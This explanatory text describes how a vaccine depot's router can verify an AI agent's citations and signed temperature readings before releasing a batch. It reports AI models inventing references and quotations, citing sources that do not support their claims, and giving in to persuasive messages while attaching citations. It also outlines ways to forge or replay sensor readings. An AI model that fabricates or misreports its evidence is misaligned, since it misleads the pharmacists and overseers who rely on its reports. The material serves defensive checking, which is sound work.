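| Claim | Evidence | Verdict | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database returned "no excursions" for batch 118 | A receipt whose query matches the release request | Supported | This query only |
| The agent may release batches | The depot's policy | Supported | Says nothing about this batch |
| The database has every reading | It has 160 of 168 | Unsupported | This week only |
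| The batch stayed in range | 160 readings in range and no second source for the other eight hours | Unresolved | Covers the recorded hours only |
| The vaccine would have survived a warm Saturday night | None yet | Not evaluated | None set |

A router that checked only whether the receipt and the agent's permission were valid would release this batch. Before releasing it, the depot should require evidence that the batch stayed in range or that the vaccine survived whatever happened on Saturday night.

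## Does the cited source exist?

The agent cited a study that found the vaccine tolerates 12 hours at up to 25 °C, which could show that it survived a warm Saturday night. But language models sometimes invent references. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), an audit of biomedical papers, points out that such references often have the correct format, plausible dates and the names of real researchers. The router must therefore confirm that the study exists before anyone considers what it found.

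### Checking a reference

A reference to an academic work normally gives its title, authors, year and venue, meaning the journal or conference that published it. Many references also include an identifier, such as a DOI (Digital Object Identifier), which is a permanent code that leads to the work's record. A typical checker works in five steps:

1. It splits the reference into these fields.
2. It looks up the identifier and retrieves the record it leads to.
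3. It searches several catalogs for the title, because no catalog is complete. Common choices are Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.
4. It compares the title, authors, venue and year with the records it has found.
5. It returns "match", "mismatch" (a similar record exists, but some details differ) or "not found".

Checkers differ most in how they compare the fields. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe one that gives the title (*t*), authors (*a*) and journal (*j*) a similarity score from 0 to 100 each and combines them:

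*S* = 0.60*t* + 0.25*a* + 0.15*j*.

A total of at least 80 counts as "verified", 60 to 79 as "partial", and anything lower as "likely hallucinated". If the agent gives the study's exact title and journal but the wrong authors, the total is 60 + 0 + 15 = 75, or "partial". If the agent leaves the authors out, the checker uses the title's score in their place and the total rises to 100. An incomplete reference can therefore score higher than an incorrect one. The year has no effect on the total.

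Neralla and colleagues tested the checker on 100 invented references from papers that NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, had accepted in 2025. It rated 66 as "likely hallucinated" and 28 as "partial", and it passed six. The 28 "partial" references had an average title score of 93.6 but an average author score of 8.1, so a comparison of titles alone would have passed many more. The test included no genuine references, so it does not show how often the checker raises false alarms.

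*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, under which a reference passes only if every field matches the record. The rule allows for different ways of writing a name, and for changes to the venue and year when a preprint, a version that authors post before formal publication, later appears in a journal.

### A working identifier can belong to another paper

A working DOI shows only that someone registered it for some document. The agent could attach a real DOI to an invented study, and the link might open an unrelated paper. The router has to compare the DOI's record with the rest of the reference.

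*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents 2,526 references for testing citation checkers, with 14 types of error among them. One type combines a real DOI with an invented title and authors. A simple checker that looked up DOIs and applied a few rules about form found only 21.8% of the faulty references.

The wrong identifier can also be an innocent mistake. In their audit, Topaz and colleagues classed a reference as fabricated only if they could not find its title in any of four catalogs. If the title existed but the identifier belonged to another paper, they classed the reference as an error. The depot's router could correct such an error by using the record it found under the title.

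### Checking a web address

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, describe a similar procedure for web addresses. Their program requests the page and reads the status code in the server's reply. If the page is missing, the program looks for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. It then returns one of four results:

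- **live**, if the server returns the page (code 200);
- **dead**, if the server cannot find the page (code 404) but the archive has a copy;
- **likely invented**, if the server cannot find the page and the archive has no copy;
- **unknown**, if the server gives another reply or none.

Many "unknown" pages are real. Academic publishers often block automated requests with code 403. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of such pages in a real browser, 99.7% were live. In another sample of 600 "unknown" addresses, 89% were live or blocked but accessible. The "likely invented" result can also be wrong, because the archive has never saved some real pages.

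If the agent cites a page of stability data that the manufacturer has since removed, the router can read the archived copy. It should also find out why the page disappeared, since the manufacturer may have withdrawn the data. A "live" result needs checking too, because some servers return code 200 with a page that only reports an error. NabaOS, which fetches every address an agent cites, faces the same problems.

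### Why "not found" does not mean "invented"

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Their first search, in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, found no match for 4.9%. Removing items that were not academic works reduced this to 2.33%, and extracting the titles again reduced it to 1.54%. About two thirds of the initial misses were therefore non-academic sources or titles that the software had read badly. The researchers then searched Google Scholar for the remaining references.

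A genuine source can go missing for several reasons:

- It may be a book, a website or an unpublished report. Topaz and colleagues left out 23% of the references in their papers because they had no identifier in PubMed, a catalog of biomedical literature. Most of these were references to websites, books and reports.
- The authors may have translated the title of a work in another language.
- The work may be too recent for the catalogs. Language models that judge references from memory have a similar problem. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of the real papers in HALLMARK's main test, and 75.9% of real papers from 2024 and 2025.
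- The search itself may have failed. Neralla and colleagues' checker gives a reference a score of zero when Semantic Scholar is too busy to answer, and a score of zero means "likely hallucinated".

Results also depend on how a checker combines catalogs. Kim and colleagues searched three catalogs for the same references. When they flagged every reference missing from at least one catalog, they caught 83.5% of the faulty references but also flagged 72.9% of the real ones. Flagging only those missing from all three reduced false alarms to 4.9% and detection to 25.1%. Requiring a reference to be missing from all three lets through real works cited with wrong details, because the catalogs contain the title. A checker can catch many of these by also flagging contradictions, such as a record with different authors. The researchers' own program, bibtex-updater, does this, and it found 82.0% of the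 faulty references and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the real ones.

The depot's router should record a failed search separately from a search that found nothing, so that it can repeat the failed one later. If a completed search finds nothing, the router can ask for the document itself. An internal report by the vaccine's manufacturer may not be in any catalog, but the manufacturer can confirm that it exists and send a signed copy.

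### How common are invented references?

Zhao and colleagues did not try to decide which individual references were invented. Before language models came into wide use, a small and fairly stable share of references had no match because of ordinary errors and gaps in the catalogs. The researchers took this share as a baseline and treated any later excess as invented. By August 2025, the excess had reached:

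- 0.39% of references on arXiv, which hosts preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science;
- 0.21% on bioRxiv, which hosts preprints in biology;
- 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities;
- 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers.

If the trend continued to the end of the year, these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The method assumes that ordinary errors did not become more common. The excess was larger in fields where more of the text appeared to come from language models, which supports the method. Most affected papers had only a few unmatched references among many good ones, so finding that most of a paper's references exist doesn't show that the rest do. The researchers also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references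 were still there.

Topaz and colleagues counted individual cases instead. They examined 97.1 million references from 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central. Their software compared each reference with the record behind its PubMed identifier, and a language model set aside differences that were only a matter of formatting. The software then searched for the remaining titles in the four catalogs. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose quickly:

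| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | One in 2,828 |
| 2025 | One in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | One in 277 |

Topaz and colleagues estimate that 91% of the references their system flagged as fabricated really were, based on a sample of 500 entries checked by three reviewers. They did not measure how many fabricated references it missed. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research, criticized the lack of detail about the method.

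The audit probably missed many invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 of them in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. An invented paper has no PubMed identifier of its own, so the audit could detect it only if the reference carried another paper's identifier. In both studies, the increase was steepest from mid-2024. Language models may not be the only cause of the increase. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), Topaz and colleagues also mention changes in which journals the archive covers and more activity by paper mills, which sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts.

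No author or editor has checked an agent's references, so the rate of invented references in published papers is a poor guide to the rate in an agent's output. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which language models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they supplied.

Rao and colleagues measured the problem for web addresses in the answers of ten commercial systems from 2024 and 2025 to 100 research questions. The share of addresses that did not work and had no archived copy ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search to 13.3% for the Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent. The two deep research agents, which carry out many searches and write long reports with many citations, had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler systems. However, OpenAI's deep research agent had a rate of only 3.5%. Another 6.6% of its addresses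 were dead links to pages that had once existed, which suggests that it had found them through a real search.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a link checker and let them correct their own answers. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an earlier trial, the smaller GPT-5 nano ran the checker but kept proposing addresses the checker had flagged, and 7.5% of its final addresses were broken. If the router runs the link checker and refuses broken addresses, keeping them out doesn't depend on the model acting on the warnings.

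### How well do checkers work?

Most of the faulty references in HALLMARK are real references that Kim and colleagues altered in a controlled way, but 108 come from published papers. The table gives results for three language models that judged the references from memory, without searching. A false alarm is a correct reference judged faulty, so each model has only one false alarm rate.

| Type of reference | Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged | GPT-5.1 flagged | Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged |
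|---|---|---|---|
| Invented venue | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Placeholder authors, such as "John Doe" | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Real paper with the wrong venue | 42% | 85% | 94% |
| Preprint presented as a conference paper | 10% | 74% | 93% |
| Real title with another paper's authors | 11% | 45% | 82% |
| All faulty references | 48% | 84% | 92% |
| Correct references (false alarms) | 5% | 41% | 16% |

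Small changes to a title are also hard to detect. GPT-5.1 caught only 58% of references such as "Attention Is All You Want", where the real title ends in "Need". Each type has 26 to 76 examples, so small differences between models mean little.

Access to catalogs raised GPT-5.1's detection rate to 96.7%, but it also raised the false alarm rate to 47.8%, because the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing. The best results came from running bibtex-updater first and sending only the undecided references to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could also run searches. Together they found 99.0% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the correct ones. Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the test, so they treat these figures as an upper limit.

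They also tried it on 341 references that ChatGPT had written for an earlier study. Bibtex-updater flagged all 139 references to invented works, but only 3 of the 12 that gave a real work the wrong authors. Researchers disagree about whether to call a reference with the wrong authors "hallucinated", and the choice changes which checker ranks first in HALLMARK. At the depot, the router can correct the reference and retrieve the heat-tolerance study if it exists under other authors' names, but if the study is invented, the claim has no evidence behind it.

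CiteAudit contains 6,475 genuine and 2,967 faulty references in two sets. Shi and colleagues made the faulty references in the generated set by altering correct ones. For the real-world set, they collected errors from actual manuscripts and checked them by hand.

| Checker | Generated set: faulty references found | Generated set: false alarms | Real-world set: faulty references found | Real-world set: false alarms |
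|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| CiteAudit's own system | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |

GPT-5.2 accepted all 3,586 genuine references in the generated set but flagged almost half of the genuine references in the real-world set, although Shi and colleagues conclude that the two sets give consistent results. References in real manuscripts are often incomplete or oddly formatted, so a depot should test a checker on references like the ones its agents produce. CiteAudit's own system did well on both sets. It searches the web, then academic sources if necessary, and requires every field to agree.

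Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five publicly available tools on 104 references that they had checked by hand.

| Tool | Problematic references found, of 33 | Correct references flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Every tool flagged more than a quarter of the correct references. The main causes were errors in extracting references from PDF files, incomplete catalogs and limits on automated searches. The references came from only three documents, so the tools' ranking could easily change with other documents.

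### How ICLR 2026 screened its submissions

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference, received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 and used software to check their references automatically. The software extracted the references from each paper and searched for them in several bibliographic databases and on the web. The program chairs describe the process in a retrospective (ICLR, 2026).

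The chairs report that the system had a "significant false positive rate" but do not give a figure. They give the example of cited papers whose non-English titles had been translated into English by the submission's authors. Area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a group of papers, therefore examined the flagged references first, and the program chairs then checked them all again by hand. At least three people reviewed each paper with a flagged reference. If a reference was confirmed as invented, the conference rejected the paper without completing its review, and authors could appeal.

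ICLR rejected 779 submissions in this way for violations of all kinds, but the chairs do not say how many involved invented references. Without that number and the number of flags, outsiders cannot calculate how often the software's flags were correct. Genuine references are far more common than invented ones, so even a small false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

The Association for Computational Linguistics took a similar approach at its 2026 conference. In a statement, its program chairs report that automatic screening followed by expert review confirmed that more than 100 already accepted papers cited works that don't exist. The chairs rejected those papers.

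Both conferences left the final decision to people. The depot can do the same with less effort, because the release of batch 118 may depend on a single study, while ICLR had to screen thousands of reference lists. If the router cannot find the study, a pharmacist can search for the original title or write to the manufacturer while the batch stays on hold.

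## Does the cited source support the claim?

Even if the router finds the heat-tolerance study and its DOI, title and authors all match, the agent may have misreported the findings. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared the model's references on orthopaedic guidelines with their PubMed records and found that 49.34% were correct in every detail. The researchers treat this figure as an upper bound on reliability, because a reference with correct details can still lead to a study that is irrelevant or does not support the claim.

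The router can apply three tests, each harder than the one before:

- **Quotation:** the quoted words occur in the source.
- **Relevance:** the passage is about the claim.
- **Support:** the passage bears the claim out.

A program can settle the quotation test. Relevance and support usually need a judgement by a model or a person.

### Matching a quotation

In *Science CUA*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe ScienceCUA, a system that turns software manuals into instructions for agents that operate scientific programs. Before an agent's output moves to the next stage, a program checks that each cited passage exists, that it belongs to the documents the agent had permission to use, and that every quotation matches its text exactly.

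To check a quotation the same way, the depot's router needs the full text of the study, and the agent has to supply the quotation and its location. Differences in line breaks and quotation mark styles can make an accurate quotation fail the comparison, so the router should standardize these in both texts first. It should not ignore differences in numbers, units or short words such as "not".

Searching a source for the agent's exact words works only if the agent quotes the source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which examines errors in AI-written research reports, warns its annotators that such a search may fail because the writer may have paraphrased. The router can avoid this problem by requiring a quotation with every cited claim. It is unclear how often agents invent quotations. Rao and colleagues list quoted text that does not appear on the cited page as a separate kind of failure,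 but they did not measure how common it is.

An exact quotation can also reverse the meaning of its source, for example if the agent leaves out the first four words of "None of the samples retained full potency after 12 hours at 25 °C." The router should extend each quotation to the whole sentence, and preferably the whole paragraph, before checking whether it supports the claim.

### An accurate quotation about another formulation

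Suppose the agent quotes this sentence exactly from the study's abstract: "The vaccine retained full potency after 12 hours at 25 °C." According to the methods section, the researchers tested a freeze-dried formulation. Batch 118 is liquid, so the result may not apply to it.

The citation passes the quotation test and a relevance test based on the product's name and the subject of heat. An entailment model that compares the quoted sentence with the claim "the vaccine tolerates 12 hours at 25 °C" should return "entails", which is correct for those two sentences. But the depot needs to know whether the liquid formulation in batch 118 tolerates those conditions. If the premise includes the methods section and the claim names the formulation, the model should return "neutral".

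The router should therefore take the formulation from the batch record and write the claim itself. It also has to give the entailment model enough of the study. The model in Alqithami's experiment accepts at most 384 tokens, roughly 300 words, so a methods section could easily be left out of the premise.

Alqithami recommends recording relevance separately from support, since a genuine passage about something else can make a claim look better founded than it is. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a NIST programme that compares search systems, also separates the two. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models divided each question into parts, which people reviewed and corrected where necessary. Assessors used these parts to grade passages from 0 to 4. A passage with only general information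 received 1, and a passage that answered one part received 2. A further check compared each sentence of an answer with the document it cited. On the 0-to-4 scale, a general guide to storing vaccines would receive 1 for the depot's question, but a router that accepted any related passage would let it through.

### How software labels support

An entailment model gives a score to each possible label, and the router needs a rule for turning the scores into a decision. In Alqithami's rule, *s* is the highest entailment score among the retrieved passages and *c* is the highest contradiction score. The validator abstains if

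max(*s*, *c*) < θ or |*s* − *c*| < *m*.

The validator returns the label with the higher score if that score reaches the threshold θ and exceeds the other by at least the margin *m*. Otherwise, it abstains. With θ = 0.90 and *m* = 0.10, scores of *s* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.30 count as support. The validator abstains on scores of 0.95 and 0.91 because the passages conflict, and on scores of 0.70 and 0.10 because neither is high enough. When it abstains, the router has no evidence for the claim and applies its fallback.

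A router can also use a general language model as a judge. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a statement and the passage it cited, and asked it to label the support as full, partial or none. Partial support is awkward for a router. A judge could give this label to "The vaccine tolerates 12 hours at 25 °C and needs no further testing" when the cited study covers only the first half. The router can split such a sentence into separate claims and require full support for each.

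Validators differ greatly in strictness. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested five validators on 208 human-labelled pairs of claims and passages from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims and related research abstracts.

| Validator | Supported claims it passed | Unsupported claims it flagged |
|---|---|---|
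| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's judge | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

The choice of validator also changes how good an agent appears. Goo and colleagues ran all five validators on the same answers from research agents, and the share of citations rated unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. A published rate of unsupported citations therefore means little without the name of the validator. The three validators that give continuous scores also tended to flag different citations. Their agreement was 0.27 to 0.30, so if two of them each flagged 100 citations, about 27 to 30 would be the same.

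Validators' error rates also vary with the material they check. DeBERTa-NLI rejected 75% of the supported SciFact claims, but no validator flagged more than about 18% of the agents' citations. A depot cannot assume that a validator's published error rates will hold for vaccine studies.

Much of the difference in strictness comes from where each validator draws the line. When Goo and colleagues adjusted the thresholds so that validators caught the same share of unsupported claims, the three with continuous scores separated good claims from bad about equally well. The researchers therefore chose AttrScore-3B, a small model that runs locally, and set its threshold as follows:

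1. Collect *n* citations that people have labelled unsupported, and sort the validator's scores for them from lowest to highest.
2. Choose α, the share of unsupported citations that may slip through.
3. Calculate *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Flag every new citation whose score is no higher than the *k*th score in the list.

With 99 labelled citations and α = 0.1, *k* is 90. If a new unsupported citation resembles the labelled ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all the scores are sorted together, so the rule flags it with at least 90% probability. The rule does not limit how many supported citations it flags.

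The guarantee fails if the new errors are harder to spot than those in the labelled examples. Suppose the labelled errors cite papers on unrelated subjects, while the depot's agent cites a source on the right vaccine but in the wrong formulation. The validator will probably give the agent's errors higher scores and may accept more than 10% of them. Goo and colleagues recommend recalibrating on unsupported citations from the field where the system will run.

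### The SciFact experiment

Alqithami used 200 SciFact claims to test whether a support check could protect an agent from persuasion. The correct label was "supported" for 82 of them, "contradicted" for 41 and "not enough information" for 77. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024.

The model first answered without evidence. In other conditions, it received up to 16 passages from a search of 5,183 abstracts, three messages presenting a majority view that opposed its first answer, or both. A language model wrote the messages without access to the correct labels. Although instructed to offer no evidence, it mentioned studies in some messages without giving a source.

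The gate checked the answer the model gave after seeing both the passages and the messages. It accepted this answer only if the entailment validator had returned the same label, the answer cited the document behind that label, and the record passed checks of its hash, context and age. Otherwise, the router kept the first answer.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No evidence | 49.0% |
| Majority messages only | 23.5% |
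| Retrieved passages only | 61.5% |
| Passages and majority messages | 33.5% |
| The same, admitting any answer that cites a retrieved document | 33.5% |
| Validator's label, or the first answer if it abstains | 50.0% |
| The gate | 53.0% |

The gate gained four percentage points over the first answers, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 9.5, so the experiment does not establish an improvement. The gate did limit the damage from the messages, which cut accuracy with retrieval from 61.5% to 33.5%. Retrieval without the messages still did better than the gate. It was right on 39 claims that the gate missed, compared with 22 the other way round.

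The gate admitted 51 answers, of which 31 were correct. The first answers to the same 51 claims had been correct 23 times. Fifteen of the admitted answers agreed with the first answer, and the other 36 changed it. Of those changes, 20 replaced a wrong answer with a correct one, 12 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and four replaced one wrong answer with another.

Requiring a citation without checking that it supported the answer was almost useless, because 132 of the 196 answers that met this requirement were wrong. Under pressure, the model could nearly always attach a retrieved document to the answer that the messages favoured.

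The entailment validator was the weak part of the gate. It labeled 108 claims and got 54 right, or 50.0%. (The table also lists 50.0% for the validator, but that figure covers all 200 claims and includes the first answers kept when it abstained.) Missing documents explain little of the error, since the search found at least one relevant document for 91.1% of the claims that had evidence. However, the system gave the validator only two sentences per document, chosen by the words they shared with the claim, and may have left out the decisive one.

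Taking the highest score among 16 passages may also have contributed. DeBERTa-NLI wrongly passed 3% of the unsupported pairs in Goo and colleagues' test. If a validator made errors independently at that rate on 16 irrelevant passages, the chance of at least one error would be about 39% (1 − 0.97¹⁶). A router can reduce this risk by testing only the passage the agent cites.

The poor result was predictable. Before the test, Alqithami tried 45 combinations of threshold and margin on other claims, but none got at least 80% of the validator's labels right. The chosen setting, θ = 0.90 with no margin, reached 56.0% on those tuning claims. A depot whose validator misses its target like this should send the citation to a pharmacist.

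Much of the gate's accuracy came from the fallback. When Alqithami kept the same 51 admitted answers but for the rest used the answer the model gave under pressure without evidence, accuracy fell to 29.5%. The gate also treated "not enough information" as an abstention, so it could not change an answer to that label, which may be the correct one for batch 118. The experiment used one small model and one validator, so stronger models could give different results.

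### How often do citations support their statements?

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models as deep research agents on questions from a set of 130. Their software extracted each cited statement and fetched the page it cited. A language model then judged whether the page was about the same topic as the statement and whether it supported the statement's facts. The table shows six of the models.

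| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim. GPT-5.4 had the best links of the six and the second-highest relevance, but the judge found support for fewer than half of its statements. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, valid links also did not ensure that the cited sources fully supported medical answers in an earlier test called SourceCheckup, even when the model could retrieve documents.

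Statements counted as unsupported may still be true. The judge gave a zero when the page contradicted a statement, but also when the page did not mention it or the judge's verdict was uncertain. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may not have been meant for all of them. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. All of these models have newer successors, which may do better.

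More searching lowered the share of statements that the cited sources supported. When GPT-5.4 was limited to two tool calls, the judge found support for 78.6% of its statements. That share fell to 45.9% with a limit of ten calls and 16.7% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80.0% with two calls to 57.9% with 150. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers suspect that the models confuse facts when they combine many sources, though the test does not show this directly. The depot's agent has one narrow question to answer, so it may do better with one study than with a hundred search results.

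Sometimes a claim is correct but cites the wrong source. *DeepTRACE* (2025), a method for auditing research agents, compares the sources each statement cites with the sources that support it. A statement might cite source 2 when sources 1 and 4 contain the fact. Goo and colleagues' system tries to repair such citations by searching the other retrieved passages for the one that shares the most distinctive words with the claim. It moves the citation only if the validator finds that this passage supports the claim, because a passage that contradicts the claim may use the same words.

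### Do automatic judges agree with people?

Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments of whether a cited source supports a claim with those of assessors NIST had trained for the task. The answers came from 45 entries to the TREC competition and covered 36 topics. On 22 of those topics, the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and they agreed with the model on 56% of 6,742 citations. If both had used each of the three labels as often as they did but assigned them at random, they would have agreed on about 34%.

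GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors. It chose "no support" for 18% of the citations, while they chose it for 35%. On the other 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before deciding, and agreement rose to 72%. Seeing that label may have influenced them, so the higher agreement does not show that the labels were better.

Human assessors also make mistakes. Another person re-examined 537 cases in which GPT-4o and the assessor had disagreed. In the cases from the 22 topics, they agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. GPT-4o sometimes confused similar terms, such as "police" and "security specialists", or ignored the end of a sentence. The assessors sometimes missed a statement in the middle of a passage, or seemed to rely on what they already knew about the topic.

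The judge was more useful for comparing systems than for deciding single cases. GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the 45 entries similarly, with a rank correlation above 0.79, where 1 means identical order. Errors on individual citations can partly cancel out in an average, but the release of batch 118 may depend on one citation. The assessors were trained readers, not specialists, and a pharmacist may be needed for a question about vaccine formulations.

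### Sources that are wrong, retracted or out of date

A source that is wrong can pass all three tests, because they only compare one text with another. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats whether a source is adequate for its intended use as a separate question, which depends on the study's design, its age, the population it covers and the authority of the institution behind it.

A retraction lookup catches some of these cases. Journals retract papers they no longer stand behind, for example because the data were false. The text often stays online, so quotations from it still match. The router can use the DOI from the existence check to search for a retraction notice. Some citation checkers already do this. Veracity, a tool by Grounded AI, flags references that are invalid, irrelevant or retracted (Nature, 2026).

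If the lookup finds a notice, the router should stop relying on the study and send the notice to a pharmacist, because the reason for it affects whether the potency data can still be used. The data may be intact if the notice concerns a dispute over authorship, but not if measurements were invented. If the lookup finds nothing, the study may still be wrong, because journals can take years to retract a paper and a manufacturer's internal report may never appear in a retraction database.

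A lookup result can also go out of date. The text of the study does not change, so the router can store the result of the quotation test. But a retraction may appear the next day, and Alqithami notes that a stored result is valid only for the revocation status under which the router obtained it. The depot should repeat the lookup just before each release.

A retraction lookup does not find sources that newer information has replaced. ScienceCUA had this problem with software manuals. Its guide to Celestia, an astronomy program, covered version 1.6.1, but the agents used version 1.7.0. An instruction could match the manual exactly and still fail in the newer version. Li and colleagues therefore had agents try the tasks in the real software, and accepted a correction only after it worked there.

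The depot can't test a citation that way without using up vaccine, but it can look for newer stability studies and compare the cited study with the manufacturer's current instructions. If the manufacturer has changed the formulation since the study, the pharmacist should ask for stability data on the version in batch 118.

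## What does a signed sensor reading prove?

Even with stability data for the right formulation, the depot needs to know how warm batch 118 got and for how long. Its evidence comes from the logger in the cold room. A valid signature on a reading of 5.1 °C shows that the holder of the logger's key signed that number. Whether the vials were at 5.1 °C depends on what happened before the signing.

### From the air in the room to the router

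| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | The air around the logger has some temperature, which may differ from that of the vials | Someone installs the logger in the wrong place, moves it, or cools the air around it |
| Sensing element | Its electrical resistance changes with temperature | The element ages and its readings drift |
| Conversion | A circuit turns the resistance into a number | A weak battery or loose contact distorts the number |
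| Firmware | The logger's built-in software turns the number into degrees Celsius | The software has a bug, or someone has altered it |
| Signing | The logger signs the finished record with its private key | Someone with a copy of the key signs invented records |
| Network | Other devices forward the record | Someone changes, repeats, delays or drops it |
| Router | The router checks the signature and the fields | The router has the wrong public key or skips a field |

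A signature on a sensor reading exposes only changes made after signing. If someone puts an ice pack next to a temperature logger, the signature still verifies, and the number is accurate for the air at that spot.

A signature protects a reading only from the point of signing, which the designer chooses. Cheap loggers often send unsigned readings to a gateway, a device that collects them and passes them on. If the gateway signs them, anyone who can interfere with the link between logger and gateway can change a reading before it is signed. Signing inside the logger makes such changes detectable, but a logger with a detachable probe will still sign whatever reading the probe delivers, even if someone has moved the probe to another refrigerator.

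### Whose key it is and what software was running

To identify a logger, the router needs a public key that belongs to that logger alone. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) describes RATS, the IETF's architecture for remote attestation, in which a device supplies evidence about its state to a distant verifier. A manufacturer can issue a signed "endorsement" for its devices' keys, which is convenient but covers every logger it sells, so a forger could buy an identical one and keep it in a working refrigerator. The depot can prevent this by listing its own loggers' public keys in the router.

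If a chip inside the logger generates the private key and never releases it, nobody can copy the key at the factory. If the factory generates the keys and loads them onto the devices, anyone there who can see the keys can forge readings. Protection on the device varies widely. Some chips resist physical attack, but Birkholz and colleagues note that for very simple devices the only real barrier may be a sturdy housing. Even a chip that perfectly protects its key can't stop altered firmware from using it to sign a false number.

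A counter protects against replay. The logger adds one to the counter for every reading and signs the counter along with the value. If the last reading the router accepted was number 5,207, it rejects a second copy of 5,207, and if the next to arrive is 5,210, two readings are missing. The counter must keep its value when the battery is changed, because if it restarts at 1, the router will reject genuine readings. A counter doesn't reveal delay, because a reading that someone held back for a day still has an unused number. To detect delay, the router needs a time limit or a nonce.

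Remote attestation deals with altered firmware. For a logger, it could work like this:

1. When the logger starts, code that nobody can change hashes the next program to run and stores the hash. That program hashes the main firmware before starting it.
2. The verifier, which may belong to the depot or the manufacturer, sends a nonce.
3. The logger signs the stored hashes together with the nonce.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with "reference values", the hashes of firmware that the manufacturer or depot has approved.
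5. The verifier signs its result, and the router uses it to decide whether to admit the logger's readings.

The logger should also tie its reading key to this process, for example by letting only approved firmware use that key. Otherwise, the approved firmware could pass the attestation while another program signs the readings.

A pass shows that the approved software was running when the logger started. The check does not cover the sensing element, so the drifted logger passes. It also doesn't establish when the logger took a measurement. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may sign values long after they were generated, and they make the signer responsible for ensuring that the values are still fresh. A logger that lost its connection on Saturday could sign all of Saturday's readings on Monday morning.

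### What the record should contain

The router can check only what the signed part of the record includes. For the depot, a useful record would have these fields:

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Device and probe | Logger 7, probe 2 | Finding the right key and noticing a replaced probe |
| Counter | 5,208 | Finding repeated and missing readings |
| Quantity, value and unit | Air temperature, 5.1 °C | Preventing a mix-up with Fahrenheit or with another quantity |
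| Accuracy | ±0.5 °C | Treating 7.8 °C as a possible 8.3 °C |
| Time of measurement and time of signing | 08:52:00 and 08:52:01 | Recognizing stored readings |
| Location | Cold room B, shelf 3 | Matching the reading to the batch |
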